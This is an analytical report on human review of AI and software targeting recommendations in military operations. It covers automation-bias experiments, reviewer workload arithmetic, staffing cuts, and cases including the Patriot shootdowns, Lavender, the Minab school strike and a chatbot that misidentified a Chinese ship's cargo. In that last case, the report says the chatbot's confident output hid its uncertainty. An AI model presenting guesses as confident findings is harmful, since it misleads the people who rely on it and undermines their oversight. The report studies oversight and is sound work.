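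In the table, participants without a time limit followed right advice about 6 points more often than wrong advice, but with the 30-second limit they followed wrong advice about 5 points more often. If that change is real, 30 seconds was too short for them to tell good advice from bad, and an approval given under that limit would be nominal. However, the change was not statistically significant (p = .102), and the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, which a hurried person might well give without any advice. On a puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9% with no limit and 32.6% with the 30-second limit.

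People may also fail to notice that they need more time. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with access to the chatbot were 11.7 points more confident in their answers than people without it, although about half of its advice was wrong. When participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right, they rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% without the rewards and feedback. A headquarters can reward careful review, but it can seldom tell a reviewer within seconds whether a plan was wrong.

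### Competing tasks

In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, 12 participants, a mix of students, officer trainees and serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves. The operator kept them on schedule, steered them around new threats and made sure they attacked the right targets, while answering questions from commanders in a chat box.

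Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13, some of which came in groups of two or three within a minute. Occasionally a chat message cancelled a target. Participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier session and one in the quieter session (p = .034). The busier session offered more chances to make this mistake, nominally three per person instead of two, but that explains little of the difference, since the error rate was 19% (7 of 36) in the busier session and 4% (1 of 24) in the quieter one.

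The experiment also compared four versions of the display, with three participants using each. The simplest was a table of times and targets. Another showed the same information as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. The most automated version gave the operator up to 30 seconds' notice, then armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action.

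Cummings and Mitchell's experiment is much better evidence about workload than about vetoes. They see signs of automation bias in the veto version because its users destroyed more cancelled targets than users of the timeline or the warnings. But users of the plain table did too, and they fired every weapon themselves, so deference to automatic firing cannot explain their mistakes. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, and with three people per version, only a very large difference could have been significant.

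The version with warnings produced the worst scores in the busier session, although it was meant to reduce workload. The warnings encouraged operators to keep asking for later attack times, which gave them more to do. Under stress, operators also treated a busy period predicted for 15 minutes ahead as seriously as one predicted for the next five, although the 15-minute prediction was quite uncertain.

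One overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, and missed six. Cummings and Mitchell report that people who temporarily concentrated on fewer drones did better, though the finding rests on very few people. A reviewer doing the same would examine some plans properly and leave the rest, instead of glancing at all of them. That is safe under approval by consent but not under approval by veto, where the unexamined plans would go ahead.

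The electronic prescribing experiment described earlier found no effect of interruptions on bias errors, so competing work probably does more harm in some tasks than in others. Drone operators had to notice a message that changed their orders, and a headquarters sends many such messages.

### A queue of plans

When plans keep arriving, the time available for each depends on a simple ratio:

load = plans per hour × minutes per review / (60 × reviewers)

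At a load of 100%, the reviewers are busy every minute. Suppose a headquarters aims for 80%, which leaves each reviewer 12 minutes an hour for surges and other work. Four reviewers who share 60 plans an hour then have 3.2 minutes for each plan. If new software raises the hourly total to 180 plans, they have 64 seconds for each, or about six seconds per pairing for a plan with ten pairings. The headquarters would need 12 reviewers to restore the 3.2 minutes.

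The headquarters cannot simply use up the spare 20%, because plans do not arrive evenly. Here is what happens when the four reviewers continue to take 3.2 minutes per plan on average, while the number of plans rises:

| Plans per hour | Load | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 2.4 minutes |
| 68 | 91% | 7 minutes |
| 72 | 96% | 18 minutes |
| 74 | 99% | 58 minutes |

These figures come from a formula that the engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. It assumes that plans arrive at random and that reviews vary in length. The waits are long-run averages, so a brief surge would cause less delay.

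The wait grows so steeply because reviewers can't save spare minutes from a quiet spell for later. When five plans arrive together, reviewers use their spare minutes after the burst to clear the backlog. Each reviewer has 12 spare minutes an hour at 80% load but fewer than two and a half at 96%, so the backlog from one burst is often still there when the next arrives. At 75 plans an hour, reviewers have no spare minutes, and the queue keeps growing.

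When reviewers are near full load, slightly shorter reviews make the wait much shorter. If the reviewers who receive 72 plans an hour take 18 seconds off each review, the average wait falls from 18 minutes to 4. Everyone in the headquarters can see the queue shrink, but a skipped check comes to light only if a strike goes wrong and somebody investigates. Reviews are therefore likely to get shorter without anyone ordering it. This is a prediction from arithmetic, since none of the three experiments above gave people a queue of plans to review.

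The formula gives the time reviewers have, but the time they need depends on how hard it is to establish independently whether a recommendation is right. Checking a weapon's sensor against the weather report might take 20 seconds, while finding out whether a building is still a barracks might take an hour and a call to another agency.

None of these experiments establishes a safe number of plans per reviewer. Boussemart and colleagues gave people one plan at a time, Shaw and Nave gave them one puzzle at a time, and Cummings and Mitchell gave everyone four drones. The earlier Tomahawk trials varied the number of missiles but measured how well people redirected them, and the later student trials did not confirm the limits suggested by the earlier ones. To find a safe number, researchers would have to vary the number of plans per hour, plant errors in the plans, and record how many plans per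 hour it takes before reviewers begin to miss the errors. The answer would hold only for plans that take about as long to verify as those tested.

A large volume of detections does not by itself make review impossible. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief says that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and raises the question of when human validation of so many becomes a fiction. If each takes 3.2 minutes and reviewers work at 80% load, validating them would take 800 working hours, or 20 people on a 40-hour week, which is not many for a country at war. Two people could do it at the 20 seconds that journalists have reported for some reviews in Gaza. The worry is more serious if most of the detections come during a few hours of heavy fighting, or if a proper check takes half an hour.

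### Who the software replaced

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System in 2022 to do targeting work with 20 people that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best-known staffing figure for planning software, and they cite as its source a 2024 analysis by their own think tank, CSET, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory.

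The figure is the number of people needed to carry out the targeting cycle. It does not separate those who checked targets from those who gathered, copied and passed on data, so we cannot tell from it how many of the 1,980 posts involved checking. It is also unclear whether either total includes lawyers and specialists in other organisations, who might catch an error.

If the 20-person team handled the same number of targets as the original team of 2,000 and worked the same hours, it had 1% of the labour. Even if all 20 people did nothing but check targets, they could match the earlier checking time only if checking had taken up no more than 20 of the original 2,000 posts. Otherwise, they spend less time checking each target than the original team did.

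Shorter review times might be harmless, because an analyst who has the imagery, the map and the latest reports on one screen can check a target faster than one who has to request them by telephone. But some of the lost checks may not have been part of anyone's job. A clerk who copies coordinates by hand may notice that they fall in a river, and staff who automate the copying will not think of the clerk as a reviewer.

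### The loss of civilian-harm staff

Another group that helps catch wrong targets has been cut. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The plan included red teams, which work independently of the planners and look for mistakes such as a wrongly identified target. Their review is sometimes a set step in the targeting process.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported in May that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives by February 2025, when officials proposed cutting much of the programme. The Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already acted as though he had approved the cuts. They lost or reassigned many of the dedicated staff and stopped funding a database of civilian harm, and the Army stopped funding red-team instructors.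 Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the inspector general that the cuts raised the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes.

The Joint Staff's vice director disputed some of the conclusions but, according to the DoD Inspector General, supplied no new evidence. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Army secretary Dan Driscoll told a House committee that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that a partial restoration may follow.

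The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) gives headcounts, partly from an unreleased Pentagon report. The department's centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Central Command's civilian-harm team went from ten to one, according to the command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper.

Not all of the 31 lost posts were for target reviewers, since the centre also trained staff and studied past operations. The change at Central Command is still striking given the pace of its operations. At five minutes per target, one specialist on a 12-hour shift at 80% load could examine about 115 of the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the war in Iran.

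Software may make up some of the loss. The Intercept reports that an AI assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. At that speed, one person could produce more than three times as many assessments as ten people without the tool. But the figure measures production time, and someone still has to check the assessments for accuracy. If one person produces as many assessments as ten used to, that person also has ten times as many to check.

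The missing database makes it harder to learn how often the checks fail. In May 2026, Cooper said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after US forces had used 13,629 munitions. With so few investigations, a command has little basis for estimating how often its approved plans are wrong, and therefore how much review they need.

### Ways to relieve the reviewers

The four reviewers in the earlier example receive 180 plans an hour and have 64 seconds for each. The experiments above did not test remedies for this situation, so comparing them has to rely mainly on arithmetic and judgment.

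Adding reviewers is the most direct remedy. Large groups also cope better with surges, because everyone is less likely to be busy at once. With twelve reviewers at 80% load, a plan would wait about 30 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 minutes with four reviewers at the same load. Eleven reviewers would still keep the wait under a minute and a half. This works only if every reviewer can review any plan, which is doubtful when plans combine aircraft, satellites and cyberattacks. Adding reviewers also doesn't help with decisions that only the commander may take. A commander who has to approve all 180 plans personally has 16 seconds for each at 80% load, however many officers have checked them beforehand.

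A headquarters could instead reduce the number of plans. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units with faster targeting will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Plans that no available weapon can carry out don't need review, and removing them loses little. Cutting further is riskier. If the software submits only the third of the plans that it ranks highest, the reviewers regain their 3.2 minutes but may never see the best plan.

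Sorting plans by risk lets reviewers spend more time on the dangerous ones. At 80% load, the four reviewers have 192 minutes of reviewing time in an hour. They could spend four minutes on each of the 30 riskiest plans, which would leave 29 seconds for each of the other 150. Suppose that nine of the 180 plans are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 70% of wrong plans in four minutes, 40% in 64 seconds and 20% in 29 seconds. If the reviewers spend an equal 64 seconds on every plan, they catch 3.6 of the nine on average. If the sorting puts six of the wrong plans in the risky group, they catch 4.8. If it does no better than chance, they catch about 2.6, fewer than without sorting. With these invented rates, sorting helps only if the 30 riskiest plans include more than 40% of the wrong ones.

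The software's confidence score would be a poor basis for sorting plans, because it can be very high even when the software is using an outdated picture of a building. The age of the imagery, the size of the weapon and the distance to the nearest homes would be better. None of them depends on the software detecting its own mistakes, and the last two also indicate how much harm a mistake would do.

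Some classes of engagement may not need individual approval. The Cipher Brief gives the example of Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented, and that people should keep individual approval for slow decisions with high stakes. If 120 of the 180 plans were interceptions of this kind, the reviewers would have 3.2 minutes for each of the other 60.

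Approving a class of engagements in advance is more honest than asking an officer to approve 120 interceptions at a glance, but it only moves the review earlier. Somebody still has to define the class carefully, because a bad definition will cause the same mistake in every engagement it covers. The software also has to recognise what belongs in the class, which the Patriot system failed to do in 2003 when it shot down friendly aircraft. Intercepting drones over open country is a plausible candidate for this kind of approval, but striking vehicles in towns is not, because whether such a strike is acceptable depends on details that nobody can anticipate when writing the rule.

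Slowing the machine protects the time reviewers spend on each plan, though it does not let them examine more plans. The software could wait until a reviewer is free and then calculate the next plan from the latest data, so that nobody reviews a plan that is already 18 minutes old. Without a visible queue, reviewers would also be less tempted to hurry. Some targets will escape as a result, and a commander has to accept this in advance, since it will be hard to accept while it is happening. The limit should work automatically, because the drone operators who could request more time made so many requests that these added to their overload.

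## Reviews of machine recommendations in real operations

Automation bias is harder to identify in real strikes than in experiments, where researchers know in advance which recommendations are wrong and can compare people who have the machine's advice with people who don't. After a strike goes wrong, investigators have to reconstruct what the machine presented and what the reviewer could have known, and they can't compare the reviewer with someone who faced the same decision without the machine. Five cases between 1988 and 2026 have left enough public evidence to attempt this reconstruction. In several, people accepted incorrect computer output, but bad data or orders explain much of what they did.

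### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks and labels aircraft and missiles, then either fires by itself or waits for an operator to confirm, depending on its mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's performance against ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. But the batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

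Late on 22 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply, and fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, they had about one minute to decide.

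Cummings says Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, but she also misdates the 2003 war to 2004. For the Tornado, the inquiry's figure of one minute is better evidence, because the inquiry had witness statements from the American side. It is also unclear whether operators had to confirm each engagement or could only veto it. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, so at least one of the friendly aircraft was probably lost under approval by consent, not because a veto period ran out.

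The Patriot crew had almost no information that contradicted the computer's wrong label, so following it was hardly a commission error. The computer's criteria had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado did not answer the query because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace picture, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

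The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would probably have changed its label for the aircraft as the flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The crew also followed their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence. The crew deferred to the machine, but they had been ordered and trained to do so, so the case is weak evidence of a bias in their own judgment.

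Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, as writing that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The British inquiry called the Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado "fully trained". Both descriptions can be true, because a crew can complete a course that does not teach them to doubt the system's label for a target.

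Trusting the label was also risky in this war because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 13 alarms, four of them for friendly aircraft. A crew who believed every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time, even though the software had classified almost every flight correctly. The real proportion was not much better. Breaking Defense puts it at two allied aircraft in 11 launches.

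The Army had some warning of this. IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, according to the Defense Science Board, so an aircraft's failure to reply was weak evidence that it was hostile. In an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a television reporter with one battery described operators who saw false ballistic missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real. Seeing a failure made the life-support students check more carefully, but there is no evidence that the crews who shot down the two aircraft had seen these false targets.

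Much less is public about the F/A-18, which was returning to its carrier on 2 April. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries mistook it for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary, and released nothing more. The summary did not explain the mistake or identify the procedures. If the soldiers skipped a required check because they believed the label, this would be a better example of automation bias than the Tornado, but they may just as well have misunderstood an order. If both batteries were running the same software, the second battery's agreement was weak confirmation.

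The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system, which might have saved the F/A-18. But the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado could already choose not to fire. They needed better information and permission to doubt the system.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

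The airliner had taken off only about seven minutes before. The crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the same time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, but they also write that the crew "did not seem to recognize" the correct information, and the crew could not have rejected a reading they had not taken in. Their mistake looks more like the one made by the life-support students, who opened the nitrogen reading and then reported the level they expected. The students' expectation came from the computer's diagnosis, while the crew's seems to have come from the warnings and the battle around them. The display may have made the mistake more likely, because it gave altitude as a number and the crew had to work out whether the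 aircraft was climbing or descending.

The same lapse of attention may lead people to follow a machine when it is wrong or contradict it when it is right. Making crews more sceptical of the machine does not stop them from contradicting it when it is right. The Navy already favoured human judgment. Several qualified sailors took part in identifying a track, and they could do it by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

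Although the Navy preferred to rely on people, it did not necessarily teach them to reason well about missing evidence. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned that IFF equipment might be faulty. The manual told crews to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that did not reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. Under that rule, a crew with a minute to decide might well have shot down the Tornado even without software to identify it.

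### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military reportedly used software called Lavender early in the Gaza war to identify suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. Lavender produced names, not engagement plans, which come later in the process. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system, although as many as 10% of its identifications were wrong.

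The magazine's sources, Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, said that the list reached 37,000 names at its peak and that a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 people would be wrongly on the list.

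A check of this kind can catch a woman whom the software has listed by mistake, but not a man whom it has confused with somebody else, however carefully the reviewer looks. If the account is accurate, the military set up the check in a way that made the approvals nominal with respect to identity. Automation bias might explain why officers were comfortable with that, but they could have behaved the same way while privately doubting every name.

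The Israeli military denies the account. It says the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it does not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts must examine each target independently. An army can have such a rule while hurried units ignore it, so the denial and the officers' account may both be partly true. Nobody outside the military can check this, because the military has not published how long reviews took or how many names reviewers rejected.

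Later reporting focuses more on the confidence thresholds that commanders accepted. Software like this gives each person a score, and somebody decides how high the score must be for a name to go on the list. The reported list had 37,000 names, of which 10% were wrong. Suppose a stricter threshold would have produced 10,000 names, of which 4% were wrong. Loosening the threshold would then have added 27,000 names and 3,300 mistakes. About 12% of the names the commander had just decided to add would be wrong, so the 10% average would understate the risk in adding them.

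That calculation does not depend on how attentive the reviewers are. A commander who sets the threshold knowing the error rate has accepted the mistakes in advance, and reviewers can correct only those that their instructions and time allow them to find. Lavender is therefore a better example of a command decision about acceptable error than of officers wrongly trusting a computer.

### Iran and the school at Minab

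The United States used the Maven Smart System on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which draws on a talk by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven combined the data, picked out the best-placed unit for a strike, and also generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude also sifted the data to flag potential targets for commanders.

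Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in May that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when. These statements describe who had authority, and would be true whether the reviews were substantive or nominal.

On the first day, two Tomahawks hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. A preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile, according to WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation in March.

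The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls and separate entrances had since divided it from the compound, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

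Nobody has established that software nominated the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials think the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school* cites a New York Times report that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and that officials thought AI was an unlikely cause. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts could all be true if the software took targets from the old list and ranked them by priority.

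Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, mentions a 2024 report that Maven was right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That comparison has little bearing on Minab if a person had entered the wrong label years earlier, because even perfect image recognition would have found a building where the database listed one.

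The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* recounts a September Bloomberg report that, according to officials involved in the investigation, some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI. They had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If that is right, they made the same kind of omission error as the reviewer who overlooks a new clinic because the software shows no warning. This is the clearest example among these cases, and it applies whether or not AI chose the target.

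Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is consistent with the officials' account, because Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it while the staff relied on a check it did not perform.

The staff were also short of time. According to Albergotti, people normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and refer any anomaly to software that compares old and new images. The officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault cut the time for finalising targets, but did not say by how much. If comparing the images of one site takes 20 minutes, 1,000 sites would take about 333 hours, which 14 analysts could finish in two days on 12-hour shifts. Checking every site was therefore probably feasible if it had been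 planned and the two days were available, but much less feasible if the staff learned of the shortened schedule at the last moment.

Outdated data is enough to explain why the school was on the list. Reviewers may have failed to remove it because they relied on Maven or because they lacked time, and the public evidence doesn't show which. Even without Maven, they might have missed the school. Albergotti points out that they had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new images with old ones. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that also hit misidentified targets, killing at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

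Officials may also have reasons to shift some of the blame to software, and a vendor has an interest in denying that its software was at fault. The full report would help, because investigators interviewed people who took part in the strike, but the Pentagon had not released it by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times reports that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

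Palantir has built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Staff now have roughly the check that some of them had apparently assumed was already in place. It may catch the next outdated label. It also gives reviewers more reason to trust the intelligence behind an unflagged target, so they could be less likely to question errors that the tools miss.

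### The Chinese ship

In the same war, officials stopped an operation that had begun with a chatbot's mistake. CNN, citing four anonymous sources, reported on 18 September 2026 that US forces had prepared in the spring to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. One source said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

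Ynetnews gives the fullest retelling of CNN's story. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation.

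Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who had the manifest and could have checked the chatbot's reading against it, although CNN's story does not establish what the manifest would have shown. The label seems less apt for the officers who received the report. It came in a format they were used to trusting, and they may not have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. If they didn't know, they could not have given the identification extra weight because it came from a machine.

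The format also removed a cue that might have made them check. An analyst who writes a report by hand has to decide how firmly to state each finding and which source to cite. Software can write equally confident paragraphs based on a guess. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty behind their data, but AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

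Nobody has explained publicly what prompted the late check or how officials found the error. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports only that officials determined the chatbot had misidentified the material. The circumstances suggest why a check was easier here than at Minab. Senior people could give their full attention to one ship, whereas the first day in Iran had more than 1,000 targets. A cargo ship is also slow, so an hour's delay would probably not have let it escape. The rule for when to check favored checking here, because a delay would have done little harm compared with the enormous loss from a mistake.

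The officials could also check the finished report with the analyst and against the original intelligence, whereas the Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado had only a symbol and no wider view of the situation. The idea that this access mattered is an inference from how the episode ended, and the published facts fit equally well with one officer happening to ask a question.

Even so, the check came very late. Nobody is known to have questioned the cargo until the report had passed from the analyst to the people planning a boarding and aircraft were in the air for the operation. A headquarters could not safely rely on the last review to catch an error that every earlier review had missed. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. A note in the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo and nobody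 had confirmed it might have brought the same scrutiny days earlier.

### The decisions nobody hears about

Cases like these become public because something went wrong, or nearly did. They cannot show how often reviewers fail, because nobody outside the headquarters knows how many wrong recommendations the reviewers stopped. Suppose one headquarters reviews 10,000 plans, 300 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 270. Another reviews 1,000 plans, 30 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch none. Both carry out 30 wrong strikes. Journalists who uncovered all 60 would find the two headquarters equally bad, even though the first stopped 90% of its wrong plans and the second stopped none.

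It is just as hard to judge how a correct approval was made. Most of the strikes on the first day in Iran would look the same from outside whether they followed a careful review or an officer clicked through a list that happened to be mostly right.

Rejections of machine recommendations become known mainly when they are dramatic. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on. He became famous because passing it on might have led to nuclear war. An officer who takes a doubtful lorry off a target list leaves at most a line in a classified log. The case of the Chinese ship would probably have left as little record if somebody had queried the cargo on the morning the report arrived, before any aircraft took off.

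## Explanations and confidence displays

The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship may not have known that its claim about the cargo came from a chatbot. A popular remedy is to have the software explain its recommendations. An explanation may help a reviewer find a wrong plan, but it may just make every plan easier to approve.

To separate these effects, an experiment has to measure how often reviewers accept correct plans and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers without explanations accept 80% of correct plans and 40% of wrong ones. If one explanation raises these rates to 90% and 50%, reviewers are accepting more plans but are no better at telling correct plans from wrong ones. If another explanation changes the rates to 85% and 20%, reviewers have become better at distinguishing them.

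Overall accuracy can hide this difference, as with the ranked icons in the Tomahawk experiment. If 30 of 1,000 plans are wrong, reviewers decide correctly 89% of the time with the persuasive explanation and 85% with the useful one, but they approve 15 wrong plans with the persuasive explanation and six with the useful one.

### Three levels of transparency

Much of the military research on explanations uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an intelligent system's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. They adapted the model from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next.

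The model sorts the information a display can give into three levels. For the plan to bomb the missile launcher at the edge of town, they might look like this:

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Glide bomb on the launcher at 14:20, to stop it firing |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints on the plan | The launcher may move soon; the nearer aircraft is short of fuel |
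| 3 | Projected outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | 80% chance of destroying it; effect of smoke on the sensor unknown |

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues think an operator may not need all three kinds of information, and that the proposed action and its projected outcome might be enough when time is short. Omitting the reasons would be risky for a strike. If a target labelled a launcher is really a lorry, the projected chance of destroying it may be just as high, and the reviewer would have to look at the reasons or the data to find the mistake.

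Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust, because an operator who better understands an unreliable system should trust it less. They also list an outcome that a count of acceptances and refusals would miss, in which the operator rightly rejects a recommendation but replaces it with another wrong choice.

### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model with people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. Participants did eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, plan A was wrong because the software lacked information, such as the commander's intent or a piece of intelligence.

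The simplest display showed only the plans. The next added reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a diagram. The fullest display also included uncertainties, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, reports how often people accepted right plans and rejected wrong ones.

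Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, ran a similar test with 60 people, most of them probably students, who supervised a convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles. Software suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. One group of 20 saw only the suggestion, another also saw a reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the report was.

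| Display | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado: plans only | 76% | 45% |
| Mercado: with reasons | 87% | 33% |
| Mercado: with reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 19% |
| Wright: suggestion only | 93% | 54% |
| Wright: with a reason | 91% | 19% |
| Wright: with a reason and its age | 94% | 44% |

(The figures for Mercado's simplest display come from subtracting the gains that Bhaskara reports, and the percentages for Wright from the average number of errors per person.)

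Reasons helped people reject wrong advice in both experiments without making them reject everything. In the convoy experiment, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 54% without reasons to 19% with them, a statistically significant drop (p = .001), while the groups did not differ significantly in how often they turned down good advice. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons.

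The explanations probably helped participants work out which of their commander's messages to check against a recommendation. These messages said whether there was activity on the route. Someone who sees only "change of route recommended" has to remember every message that might bear on it, but if the display also gives the reason as fog at a particular place, they know which message to compare it with.

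Neither experiment found that the fuller displays increased decision time or workload. In the convoy experiment, people took an average of 7.6 seconds to decide without a reason, 7.5 with a reason, and 8.1 with a reason and its age. But the simulation paused once they acknowledged a suggestion, so nothing happened on the road while they read. A few more words for each of ten pairings could slow a reviewer much more when other plans are waiting.

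The software was also wrong in about a third of cases, which gives people good reason to read the explanations. In Mercado's experiment, the information in the explanations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. In a headquarters, when a plan is based on wrong data, its explanation usually will be too.

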